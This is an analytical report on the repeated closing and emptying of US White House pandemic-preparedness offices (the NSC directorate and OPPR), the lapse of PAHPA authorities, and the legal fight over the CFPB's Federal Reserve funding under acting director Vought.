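Some of that office's work outlasted it. Bernard was the White House's lead official on Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion program to develop and buy treatments for biological and other attacks. The 2004 law that created the program also expanded the government's power to allow emergency use of unapproved medical products, and regulators used that power for the COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

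President Obama merged the staffs of the two councils on May 26, 2009. The White House (2009) promised several new directorates, including one for "resilience", and Benton Institute's *Obama Integrates Security Councils, Adds New Offices* lists pandemics among that directorate's duties. But Daniel Kaniewski, who had worked on homeland security for Bush, wrote that the merger had not kept the biodefense directorate, and Bernard, another former Bush official, also counts 2009 as an abolition. Obama's officials could have replied that the work continued under a new structure, as Trump's officials said nine years later.

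Bernard says the 2009 merger happened because the new administration saw no big epidemic coming. That can't fully explain it, because a new influenza virus, H1N1, had reached the United States a month before the merger was announced. Obama had ordered the review of White House staffing in February, before anyone had identified the virus, and he went ahead with the merger during the outbreak.

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 exposed the lack of a central team. *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, by J. Stephen Morrison (2018) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a slow, improvised American response until Obama appointed Ron Klain in October to coordinate it. Without a clear federal policy on travelers from West Africa, several governors had begun to quarantine returning medical workers. Just Security's *Lessons Ignored* recounts that Klain's team settled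 the dispute by routing all travelers from the affected countries through five airports for screening and having local health departments monitor them for 21 days. This required airlines, border officers, the CDC and the states to act together, and no single department could order all of them to do so.

Only two people caught Ebola inside the United States, but Americans ranked it the country's third most urgent health problem in a poll cited in *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. The White House created the directorate in the fall of 2016, about two years after Klain's appointment and only months before Obama left office. Beth Cameron, who had designed it, was its first senior director.

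The White House therefore had a dedicated unit for only about half of the time between August 1998 and January 2021. The anthrax letters, the 2014 Ebola epidemic and COVID-19 all arrived while it had none. This timing is weaker evidence against abolishing the units than it looks, because a crisis that arrives during a gap prompts a president to create a new unit. SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, spread in 2003 while Bernard's office existed, so nobody had to create one.

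Bernard blames the repeated closures on the culture of national security officials, who are used to dealing with armies and foreign governments. He said each new foreign policy chief decided that the unit's work was a health issue and sent it to the Department of Health and Human Services. He noted that nobody would close the council's Russia office because a new adviser wasn't interested in Russia. Lewis's finding about changes of party fits the reversals of 2001, 2009 and 2025, but not the one in 2018, when the president was the same one who had kept the directorate for over a year. Bernard's explanation fits 2018 better, because the president had a new national security adviser.

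### How a single decision can close a unit

The National Security Act of 1947 created the National Security Council but left presidents largely free to organize its staff. A president, or an adviser acting for the president, can close a directorate by giving its members new supervisors. Congress doesn't vote on the change, and the public notice and comment required for agency rules don't apply to the president's staff. The Senate doesn't confirm the council's senior directors, so it has no nomination hearing where it could ask why a post is empty. Many of the staff are on loan from other agencies that keep paying them, so a closure may not show up in the budget.

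When a reporter asked Trump in March 2020 about closing the directorate, he said, "I don't know anything about it." FactCheck.org's *Dems Misconstrue Trump Budget Remarks* (2020) found that Democrats had no good evidence for calling this a lie, because the video they relied on showed him answering a question about budget cuts. If his answer was true, the directorate could be closed without the President's attention.

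Funding was harder to eliminate than the directorate itself. The week the directorate closed, the administration asked Congress to cancel $252 million left over from the 2014 Ebola response. The request needed a vote, and the administration withdrew it in June after objections.

President Biden gave the restored directorate a firmer basis than it had in 2016. He ordered in the White House's *Executive Order 13987* (2021), signed on his first day in office, that there "shall be" such a directorate, led by a senior director. A successor could end that requirement only by publicly revoking the order. Trump did so exactly four years later, in a single line of a 2025 order about leaving the World Health Organization. The same order directed the national security adviser to set up whatever biosecurity directorates "he deems necessary and appropriate", so the adviser could again decide whether to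 have the unit and how large it should be.

Congress could make the unit permanent. It has legislated on the council's staff before, capping the number of professional staff at 200 in December 2016. In 2019, Gerald Connolly, a Democrat, and Steve Chabot, a Republican, introduced a House bill to require a senior official for global health security on the council, but it did not become law. Congress later created OPPR, which had its own weaknesses, as a separate office.

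The cycle may now be starting again. In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House brought the epidemiologist Rachel Idowu back to the council as director for biological response, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* links the administration's renewed interest in biosecurity to fears that AI could help people carry out biological attacks. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still called for the White House to restore its capacity.

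### The 2018 reorganization

John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and had already announced that he would shrink the council's staff. Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser, who would have led the response to a biological crisis, resigned the day after Bolton started. Timothy Ziemer, a retired rear admiral who had run the government's malaria program under Bush and Obama, had led the pandemic directorate since April 2017. His last day was May 8, 2018, according to a report in the Press Herald. The Congolese government declared a new Ebola outbreak the same day.

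Other accounts give slightly different dates. J. Stephen Morrison puts the closure on May 9, while Klain later wrote that it happened on the day Bolton took over, which is about a month too early.

A council spokesman said Ziemer had left "on the warmest terms", but a person familiar with the changes told the newspaper he had been pushed out after trying to save his team. He moved to the government's foreign aid agency, and the White House did not replace him. Two members of his team joined a unit responsible for weapons of mass destruction, and another official's position moved to a unit for international organizations. An unnamed administration official said, "we lost a little bit of the leadership, but the expertise remains".

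In September 2018, the administration issued a national biodefense strategy and made the health secretary, Alex Azar, chair of a new cabinet-level committee to carry it out, as Army Technology reported. There was a practical case for choosing Azar, whose department had most of the relevant experts and money, but a health secretary has no authority over the defense or homeland security secretaries. Biden's 2021 order returned coordination of biodefense preparedness to the national security adviser.

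### What the merger changed

Cameron wrote in the *Washington Post* in March 2020 that closing the directorate had left it unclear who would coordinate a pandemic response. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the nonprofit where she then worked, summarized her view that the closure had contributed to a "sluggish domestic response". Tim Morrison, a former council official (not the CSIS scholar of the same surname), replied in the *Post* three days later.

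In *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office*, Morrison argued that the administration had combined three overlapping directorates: arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health and biodefense. In the year he led the combined directorate, he wrote, its staff drafted the biodefense strategy and an order on modernizing flu vaccines, and coordinated American help against Ebola in Congo. He thought that bringing related experts together had made the team stronger. He also defended the wider cuts because the council's staff had quadrupled to nearly 400 between the Clinton years and Obama's second term, and officials from both parties thought it too large.

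Most of the facts in the two accounts are compatible. On the council's staff, directors are the specialists and a senior director leads each directorate. A council spokesman told the *Post* that the reorganization had eliminated no director-level positions. That may well be true, but it did eliminate Ziemer's position, which was one level higher. CNN (2020) reported that another official with similar duties had less authority than Ziemer. Morrison's account also leaves out the position that went to the international organizations unit. He inherited the combined directorate, so he had not led the team before the merger.

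*Lessons Ignored* argues that specialists without a senior director had little chance of reaching decision-makers. It also dismisses the Ebola outbreak in Congo as a test of the merged directorate, because it never seriously threatened the United States. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, was more restrained. When Connolly asked him at a hearing whether the closure had been a mistake, he said he "wouldn't necessarily characterize it as a mistake" but that it would be nice to still have the office.

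The merger is hard to defend as recalibration. The evidence of overstaffing concerned the council as a whole, and the administration itself said the merger kept the directorate's specialists, so it saved little. Nobody claimed that the risk of a pandemic had fallen. In November 2019, a bipartisan group convened by CSIS recommended restoring the senior post, and 27 senators asked for the same on February 18, 2020, according to PolitiFact. The White House was not required to act on either request.

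### Whether the directorate would have mattered in 2020

Cameron told Cheddar in *Former White House Pandemic Official Calls for Unified Response to Reopening* that the country would "definitely" have been better prepared with a senior team that worked only on pandemics. She knew the job better than almost anyone, but she was defending an office she had built. Her claim is more convincing for some parts of the response than for others.

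The argument is weakest on supplies. Bernard listed masks, ventilators and extra hospital capacity among the things the government could have arranged in advance. But the stockpile of N95 masks had been depleted since 2009, including the year and a half when the directorate existed. A White House directorate can urge a department to buy masks, but it has no budget to buy them itself. Luciana Borio, who handled medical preparedness on Ziemer's team, said at a symposium the week the directorate closed that she feared the country was not ready for pandemic flu.

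A directorate could have helped most in the early weeks. Trump announced a coronavirus task force on January 29, 2020, nine days after doctors confirmed the first American case. He gave the homeland security adviser, Bossert's latest successor, no role on it. A senior director with an experienced team might have brought the agencies together sooner and, when the CDC's test failed in February, pushed them to let other laboratories supply one. Infections that double every four days grow about elevenfold in two weeks, so even small delays matter. Klain's work in 2014 suggests that a coordinator with the President's backing can settle disputes between agencies quickly, but a senior director in 2020 might not have had that backing.

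Later in the year, the President and the governors made the most important decisions. At a House hearing, the chair cited an estimate by Deborah Birx, the task force's coordinator, that the best possible measures could have saved more than 130,000 lives. That figure covers choices about how to slow the virus in 2020 and early 2021. It doesn't measure the effect of losing the directorate, which could only have advised on those choices. Birx and Fauci had direct access to Trump and still could not persuade him to adopt some of the measures they wanted.

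Critics often cite an unused 2016 plan as further evidence of what the country lost. The Obama White House's "Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats and Biological Incidents" told officials what to ask and decide at each stage of an outbreak. Amanpour & Co.'s *Why Was the Government Pandemic Playbook Left on the Shelf?* names Cameron as its author. Trump's staff received a briefing on the playbook in 2017, but Benen's (2026) *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* quotes Politico's phrase that it was "thrown onto a shelf". An official told Politico that newer plans had replaced it. The directorate was still open in 2017, so having it did not ensure that the new administration would adopt the plan. If it had stayed open, though, someone in the White House in January 2020 might have known the playbook well and practiced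 using it.

The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness in October 2019, 17 months after the directorate closed. NTI produced the index with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The average country scored only 40.2 out of 100, and the index warned that no country was fully prepared. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. One country's bad result isn't enough to dismiss the index as a way of comparing others. The top rank doesn't show that the directorate was unnecessary, because the index relied mostly on published information about things such as laws, plans and laboratories, and losing one senior official and a small team changed very little of that.

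## The pandemic office that the law required and the White House left empty

Unlike the pandemic directorate, OPPR exists by statute, so no president can abolish it without Congress. The second Trump administration instead let the office's staff leave and did not replace them. The office was empty from mid-2025 until July 2026, when the White House put one official in charge of it. On November 30, the administration gave that official another job.

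### What section 2104 requires

Section 2104 of the PREVENT Pandemics Act creates the office and the post of director. The director is paid the same as the deputy secretary of a large department, but the President appoints the director without Senate confirmation. The health department's assistant secretary for preparedness, a lower-ranking official, needs to be confirmed.

Most of the director's duties consist of advising the President and getting agencies to work together. The director leads a working group of departments and, with the health secretary, chairs the body that coordinates work on vaccines and treatments for emergencies. The U.S. Code also sets some deadlines:

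| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Review federal plans and past responses for gaps | December 29, 2023 |
| Report to the President and two congressional committees on threats and readiness | June 29, 2024, then every two years |
| Publish an outlook on biological threats over the next five years | Within the office's first year, with a revision at least every five years |
| Appoint someone to deal with affected industries | Within 10 days of the start of a federal response |

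The second report to Congress fell due on June 29, 2026, when the office had neither a director nor staff to write it.

Besides lacking a staffing minimum and dedicated money, the law sets no deadline for appointing a director, names nobody to act when the post is empty, and attaches no consequence to a vacancy. When an agency head needs Senate confirmation, an acting head can typically serve for only 210 days, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). That limit puts some pressure on a president to nominate somebody. The President can choose OPPR's director alone, so the limit doesn't apply, and the White House can leave the post empty indefinitely without missing a deadline.

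### What the office did

The Biden White House opened the office on July 21, 2023, nearly seven months after the law passed. Friedrichs started on August 7, according to AHA's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023).

Friedrichs had no budget. CNN's Goodman, in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, reports that he estimated the office needed about $6.8 million, or roughly two cents per American, to do everything Congress had assigned to it. Congress eventually added money to the Executive Office of the President's budget but did not set it aside for OPPR. He borrowed staff from other agencies, which kept paying their salaries. This let him build a team without an appropriation, but most of the team had other jobs to return to.

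Accounts of the team's size differ. NOTUS reported a peak of 15 employees in 2024, while Goodman gave a figure of about 20 people. Nikki Romanik, the former deputy director, wrote in Think Global Health that the team had more than 20 experts. Some of these counts may leave out people on loan.

The office's main test was H5N1 bird flu, which officials detected in dairy cattle in March 2024. Friedrichs then held daily calls with the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Department of Agriculture and other agencies. The calls later dropped to three a week, then to one a week by the end of the Biden administration. He told Goodman that the calls gave every agency the same facts and the reasons for each decision. Goodman credits the office with spending $2.8 billion on measures such as compensating dairy farmers and testing milk. The office had no budget, so it must have steered spending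 by other agencies.

OPPR's staff also wrote a Playbook for Biological Incident Response, which drew on lessons from earlier outbreaks. Romanik adds that they mapped government spending on emergency drugs, vaccines and tests to find gaps, and worked with US allies to secure supplies of critical drugs.

Most of these accounts come from people who ran the office. They are good evidence that it brought agencies together and produced plans, but they cannot show how much worse the outbreaks would have been without it.

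### How the office emptied

While campaigning in April 2024, Trump told *Time* magazine that he would probably disband OPPR, which he considered expensive and potentially wasteful because pandemics are hard to predict. The objection about cost is weak because the office had no budget of its own. The difficulty of predicting pandemics is a better argument against buying large stocks of a drug for one disease than against employing 20 people to coordinate the response to any pandemic.

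On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order that gave OPPR's director a seat on the National Security Council. He did not appoint a director. According to Romanik's article, all six OPPR staff members the administration inherited had left by the end of June 2025. The White House also removed the office's pages from its website.

For much of that time, the public had reason to think that OPPR had a leader. In February 2025, CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office* reported that the President had chosen Parker, a veterinarian and former senior health official, to lead the office. Infectious disease experts were relieved, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025). Parker had actually become the National Security Council's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. Officials later told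 STAT that the White House never corrected the reports, according to a passage quoted in hogvet51's *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*. NOTUS still described Parker as OPPR's appointed leader in July 2026. The mistake probably reduced the pressure to fill the post.

Parker took over some of OPPR's work and supervised one of its remaining staff members. Raj Panjabi, who had held a similar council post under Biden, saw advantages in this. The council has a strong process for settling policy, and its members can use a computer system that others in the government sometimes cannot. He also liked having one person in one office responsible for the work.

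Senator Patty Murray, the Washington Democrat who with Republican Richard Burr wrote the bill that created OPPR, objected that Congress had meant the office to be separate and to answer to Congress. The move also made the work harder for outsiders to follow, because people can request OPPR's records but the law shields the council's from disclosure.

Panjabi's argument depended on Parker having enough staff. According to Romanik's article, Parker began with a small team left over from the Biden administration, but its members gradually left. He spent months trying to hire more people for his directorate, according to the STAT passages, and resigned in July 2025 after about six months in the job. The directorate then had one part-time employee, and OPPR had no staff. Early in Parker's tenure, Friedrichs told Goodman that he had never had a chance to meet Parker and hand over the office's work.

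The bird flu response continued, but with less coordination. Agencies held some joint meetings about twice a month, according to one of Goodman's sources, and lowering egg prices became a leading goal.

### Who leads the office now

In early July 2026, during the Ebola outbreak in Congo, the White House brought in Sara Brenner to lead OPPR, where she was the only official. Brenner, a physician, had been second in command at the FDA before becoming a senior counselor to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

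Two former health officials told NOTUS that Brenner was experienced and well placed to improve pandemic policy. She had helped run the FDA's COVID-19 response under Biden, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*. CIDRAP reported in *Kennedy appoints 'MAHA mom' to top FDA post* that she has also questioned whether COVID-19 vaccines benefit children.

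Her formal position is less clear than her role. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* listed her as director on November 10, 2026, after its June edition had marked the post vacant. But a White House spokesperson said she was "on detail from HHS", meaning on temporary loan from the health department, while section 2104 calls for the President to appoint the director. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, has requested records of her appointment.

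On November 30, the administration named Brenner acting commissioner of the FDA. BioSpace reported that the man she is replacing was due to leave on December 4. None of the reports by BioSpace, ABC News, CIDRAP and CBS News (*Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*) mentioned that she had been leading OPPR.

Brenner is therefore the last person known to have led OPPR. As of early December, the White House did not appear to have named a successor or said whether she would try to do both jobs. The office is probably empty again unless she has kept the post, in which case its only official also has to run the agency that regulates the country's drugs and much of its food.

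### The work of three councils

The White House disputes that it abandoned the work. When Parker left, a spokesperson said it had moved the biosecurity portfolio to the Homeland Security Council. Officials replied that the directorate had no working staff, whichever council it belonged to. In July 2026, the White House told NOTUS that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together to cover both foreign and domestic needs.

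Sharing the work is reasonable in principle, since a pandemic involves border controls and foreign aid as well as hospitals. Congress had planned for this by making OPPR's director a member of both the National Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council. With three councils and no strong central office, it is harder to know who should settle a dispute. One former official told NOTUS that agencies sometimes need somebody to "break the tie and say who's in charge". Panjabi had praised having one person responsible.

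Former officials worried more about the number of staff. One said that nobody could run OPPR as "an army of one". Bryon Cohen, a former adviser to the office, said that Brenner and Rachel Idowu, the epidemiologist who had returned to the National Security Council, were very capable but needed a full staff. Most of these critics served under Biden or spoke anonymously, so they are not neutral.

The delay in the administration's own policy on risky research is better evidence that leaving the office empty did harm. In 2025, Trump ordered a pause in "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, and gave the White House science office up to 180 days to issue new guidelines. The guidelines had still not appeared in July 2026. A former official blamed constant turnover among the few people who worked on the subject. The administration wanted this policy, so opposition to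 it cannot explain the delay.

The new playbook may have fared little better than the one from 2016. OPPR's staff gave it to the National Security Council in 2025 as the office was closing. One former official thought the council had consulted it but didn't know whether anyone was following it.

### Why a court is unlikely to fill the office

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, told Goodman that a president cannot dismantle an agency Congress created. But that rule protects OPPR only if someone can enforce it, and a lawsuit would face several obstacles.

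To sue in federal court, a person must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. An empty OPPR may slightly raise the risk for everyone, but hardly anyone could prove that a staffed office would have kept them from falling ill. The Supreme Court has also made it hard for members of Congress to sue as individuals, even though they have an obvious complaint. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), it ruled that six members could not sue over a new law that they claimed had weakened their votes.

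A plaintiff would also have trouble finding the right defendant. Most lawsuits over government inaction rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to agencies. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under that Act, and under section 2104 the President chooses the director.

Judges can sometimes order an official to perform a duty, but only one that leaves no room for choice. The director "may" hire "not more than 25" people, so hiring no one complies with the law. The duty to have a director is firmer, but a judge could not pick the person, and the President could comply by appointing someone, giving them no staff and ignoring their advice.

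Courts have occasionally enforced more definite duties against a White House. In 1973, a federal judge stopped the Nixon administration from closing the Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency that, like OPPR, was part of the Executive Office of the President. Congress had funded the agency, and its employees and the local groups it supported could show that closing it would harm them. A year later, an appeals court ruled that President Nixon had violated his legal duty to give federal workers a pay increase. Judges have also issued orders protecting the CFPB, which likewise has many employees and definite legal duties. OPPR gave out no grants, and most of its staff had jobs elsewhere, so few people have a comparable claim.

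Congress has other ways to apply pressure, such as hearings and conditions on spending. Democrats will be able to call hearings on the vacancy when they take control of the Senate in January 2027. But the Senate does not confirm the director, so it cannot use a confirmation hearing to demand answers, and the President could veto any binding condition on spending.

### The preparedness law that expired

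OPPR's statute has no end date, but many provisions of the wider law on health emergencies, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), expire after a set number of years unless Congress renews them. Congress passed PAHPA in 2006, after the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), from the health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, describes how some federal medical teams waited on September 11 without clear instructions about where to go. PAHPA brought earlier reforms into one framework and created the post of assistant secretary for preparedness and response.

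Its core authorities expired in 2023, according to *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). They support programs that pay for drug and vaccine development, maintain the Strategic National Stockpile, and help hospitals and local health departments prepare.

The lapse did not close these programs, because Congress can keep funding programs after their authorization expires. In November 2026, KFF still listed officials leading the health department's preparedness agency and BARDA, its arm for developing medical products. By then, OPPR had only one official even though its statute was permanent, while the department was running programs under expired authorities.

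Trahan's office argues that the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies and for companies that make emergency medical products. This is plausible, since a company that doesn't know whether the purchasing program will last may hesitate to develop a vaccine that only the government would buy. The harm is hard to measure because it is mostly investments that companies never make.

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, introduced a bill to renew PAHPA on November 24, 2026, more than three years after the lapse began. The authorities ended because Congress failed to act, which required no vote against preparedness. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

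## Funding outside annual appropriations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

OPPR never had its own budget. The CFPB has a source of money that Congress doesn't have to renew each year, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. But within a year, the agency's acting director had stopped requesting money, and he resumed only after a judge ordered him to.

### How the agency gets its money

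Each quarter, the CFPB's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" for the agency's work and requests it from the Federal Reserve by letter. By law, the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings", up to a yearly cap. The Federal Reserve has no control over how the agency spends the money, and the committees that write annual spending bills may not review the transfer. The agency keeps unspent money for later years.

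Funding the CFPB through the Federal Reserve costs taxpayers about as much as an appropriation would, because the Federal Reserve normally pays its net income to the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) explains that the difference is who controls the amount. Other financial regulators also operate outside annual appropriations, but they generally get their money from investment income or from charges to the firms they oversee, such as the FDIC's premiums.

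Congress chose this design partly because of an earlier failure in regulating Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government had to take over in September 2008. Before 2008, their regulator needed Congress to approve its budget every year. The Senate committee that drafted Dodd-Frank concluded that this had exposed the regulator to political pressure and made it less effective. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Rise Economy v. Vought*, Chris Dodd and Barney Frank, the law's main sponsors, have since told a court that Congress saw unreliable funding for financial regulators as one cause of the crisis. The center wrote their brief, so its account is not neutral.

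### The cap after the 2025 budget law

Dodd-Frank based the CFPB's funding cap on the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, which were $4.98 billion. From fiscal 2013, the CFPB could draw up to 12 percent of that figure, or $597.6 million, plus an annual increase that follows the pay and benefits of state and local government workers. This adjustment protected the cap from inflation, which erodes a minimum wage fixed in dollars, but it did not make the cap grow with the amount that Americans borrow.

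The 2025 budget law changed 12 percent to 6.5 percent and left the rest of the formula alone.

| | At 12 percent | At 6.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount, fiscal 2013 | $597.6 million | $323.7 million |
| Cap for fiscal 2025 | $823 million | $446 million |
| Cap for fiscal 2026 | About $862 million | $466.8 million |

The government gave the $466.8 million figure in a court filing, according to Mondaq (2026). It is about 44 percent more than the starting amount of $323.7 million, and the same increase would raise $597.6 million to about $862 million. The law therefore lowered the agency's maximum draw for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, by about $395 million.

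Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee had first tried to set the share at zero. The Senate parliamentarian advised that this could not be included in a budget bill passed by simple majority, so they settled on 6.5 percent. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with the Vice President breaking the tie.

Being funded outside annual appropriations may have made the CFPB easier to cut in this case. Budget bills of this type can change permanent funding such as the CFPB's, but they generally cannot set the amounts in annual spending bills, which normally need 60 votes in the Senate. A minority of senators can therefore often block a deep cut to an agency that depends on annual appropriations, though that agency faces a vote every year. The CFPB avoids the yearly vote but is vulnerable to a cut whenever one party controls both chambers and the White House.

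### The Supreme Court's ruling in 2024

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. Trade groups for payday lenders argued that the CFPB's funding broke this rule because the agency could choose its own amount every year without returning to Congress. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022.

In May 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that identifies a source of public money and what the government may spend it on. He concluded that Dodd-Frank did both, and that nothing in the Constitution's text or history required Congress to approve the funding every year.

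The ruling left Congress free to change the arrangement, which it did 14 months later. It also did not settle what counts as the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", because the lenders had not based their case on that question.

### The quarters without a request

President Trump fired Rohit Chopra, the CFPB director appointed by President Biden, early in 2025. He did not need to give a reason because in 2020 the Supreme Court had struck down the director's protection from dismissal. Trump then made Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, acting head of the agency. Vought later told a House committee that the CFPB should not "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

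On February 8, 2025, Vought requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the coming quarter, writing that the agency's reserves were "more than sufficient". The CFPB's list of these letters, *Funds transfer requests*, has no further request until January 9, 2026. The table gives the amounts for two fiscal years, which run from October to September.

| Quarter | Date of request | Amount | Head of the agency |
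|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | October 8, 2024 | $248.9 million | Chopra |
| January–March 2025 | December 19, 2024 | About $245 million | Chopra |
| April–June 2025 | February 8, 2025 | $0 | Vought |
| July–September 2025 | No letter | $0 | Vought |
| October–December 2025 | No letter | $0 | Vought |
| January–March 2026 | January 9, 2026 | $145 million | Vought |
| April–June 2026 | March 30, 2026 | $75.8 million | Vought |
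| July–September 2026 | July 28, 2026 | $51.7 million | Vought |

Mick Mulvaney set a precedent as acting director in Trump's first term, when he requested nothing for one quarter of fiscal 2018 and used reserves instead, according to the Congressional Research Service. This showed that an acting director could stop the transfers with a letter. Requests then rose every year until 2024, so the episode did no obvious lasting damage to the agency's funding.

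The reserves were supposed to make the agency more secure, but they also let Vought stop the transfers without immediately closing the agency. The reserves fell from $350 million in April 2025 to $115 million at the end of September. The agency then spent $108 million in one quarter.

Vought's requests for fiscal 2026 total $272.5 million, compared with the $729.4 million that Chopra requested for fiscal 2024. The new law lowered the cap to about $263 million below Chopra's figure, and Vought requested about $194 million less than the cap allowed.

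Vought also asked for slightly less than his own estimate of what the agency needed. In November 2025, he told Congress and the President that legally required work would cost $279.6 million in fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Tells President, Congress It Will Need $279.6 Million* (2025). The leftover reserves more than covered the difference. Even so, he wrote in *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (Vought, 2026) that he was requesting the $51.7 million to comply with a court order and that the agency could do its legal duties with a "significantly smaller budget".

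### The argument about "combined earnings"

Vought's first reason for requesting no money applied only while the reserves lasted. In November 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gave him another by concluding that the Federal Reserve had no earnings from which to pay the CFPB.

The Federal Reserve earns interest on the bonds it owns and pays interest on the money that banks keep with it. When it raised short-term rates in 2022, its payments to banks rose above its income from bonds it had bought when rates were low, and it began losing money that September. It could keep paying the CFPB because a central bank cannot run out of dollars. It recorded its losses as a "deferred asset", an amount it would recover from future profits before resuming payments to the Treasury.

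The Justice Department's *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* interprets "earnings" to mean profits. Since the Federal Reserve had none available, the opinion advised the director to report the shortage to Congress and the President, as another part of the law provides. In practice, this would have made the CFPB ask for an appropriation, which Congress had designed the agency's funding to avoid. The administration told the courts that the agency expected to run out of money in early 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Signals CFPB Funding May Lapse in Early 2026* (2025).

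Ace Cash Express, a payday lender that the CFPB was suing, had already tried a version of this argument. It asked a court to dismiss the case because the Federal Reserve was operating at a loss, but failed. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Officials Face More Pushback on CFPB Funding Argument* (2025) reported that former Federal Reserve officials also disputed the Justice Department's interpretation.

Three federal trial judges then rejected it.

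| Date | Judge and court | Who sued | Main points of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2025 | Amy Berman Jackson, Washington, D.C. | The employees' union and others | "Earnings" means revenue; refusing to ask for money violated her earlier order to keep the agency working |
| March 2026 | Edward Davila, Northern California | Three nonprofit groups | The director cannot define the Federal Reserve's earnings and must request what the agency needs |
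| September 25, 2026 | Ann Aiken, Oregon | 22 states and the District of Columbia | The refusal broke both administrative law and the constitutional separation of powers |

Jackson's ruling had the most immediate effect. In March 2025, she had ordered the administration to keep the agency running while the union's lawsuit continued. In December, she decided that Vought could not avoid that order by letting the money run out, as Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB’s Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* explains. She found that his interpretation of "earnings" conflicted with the word's plain meaning and with how everyone involved had applied the law until then. Ten days later, Vought requested $145 million but noted that he disagreed with her, Banking Dive reported.

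Davila's order may last longer because it does not depend on the union's case. As *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue To Ask Federal Reserve For Funds* (Kaplinsky, 2026) points out, the order requires the administration to keep requesting what the agency reasonably needs and has no end date. Davila also warned that the government's interpretation would probably cut off the agency's money during economic upheavals, when consumers most need protection. That is less certain than he suggests, because the Federal Reserve's profits grew after the 2008 crisis and its recent losses came from a rapid rise in interest rates. But he was right that the agency's funding would come and go for reasons unrelated to its work.

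Aiken found that the Justice Department's definition of "earnings" is flawed because it subtracts interest payments, but not other expenses, from the Federal Reserve's income, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026). If the Federal Reserve took in $150 billion in a year, paid $145 billion in interest and spent $10 billion on everything else, it would lose $5 billion but have "earnings" of $5 billion by the government's method. By Aiken's method, it would have earnings of $150 billion, and the cap would still limit the CFPB to less than half a billion dollars. Her ruling was also the first of the three to rest partly on the Constitution, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

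Alan Kaplinsky, a lawyer at Ballard Spahr, defends the administration's interpretation in Consumer Finance Monitor. He argues that Jackson misread the text and ignored the accounting principles that govern the Federal Reserve. He also thinks that letting the agency draw on the Federal Reserve's revenue when the Federal Reserve is running losses creates a new problem under the Constitution's rule on appropriations. He objects to Jackson's reliance on past practice because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should not defer to an agency's interpretation of a law. He says he takes no position on whether closing the CFPB would be good policy, but he thinks the agency should ask Congress if it needs more money.

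Kaplinsky's best argument is that people often use "earnings" to mean a company's profits. Aiken's finding weakens it, because the Justice Department did not use the ordinary accounting meaning of profit either. The 2024 ruling on deference gives him little help, since it prevents a judge from simply accepting either the CFPB's old interpretation or the new one. A judge may still treat years of consistent practice as evidence of what the words mean.

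No appeals court has decided the question. The Federal Reserve had returned to profit by March 2026, which makes the question less urgent, but unless a higher court settles it, a later acting director could raise it again after another period of losses.

### Fewer staff and less enforcement

In early 2025, Vought tried to cut the CFPB's staff from about 1,700 to 200. Jackson's March 2025 order prohibited mass layoffs that would stop the agency from doing the work Congress requires, but it could not stop employees from leaving. According to Mondaq (2026), the CFPB had 1,723 employees before the cuts and about 1,174 when it gave the appeals court a revised plan in spring 2026, a loss of 32 percent.

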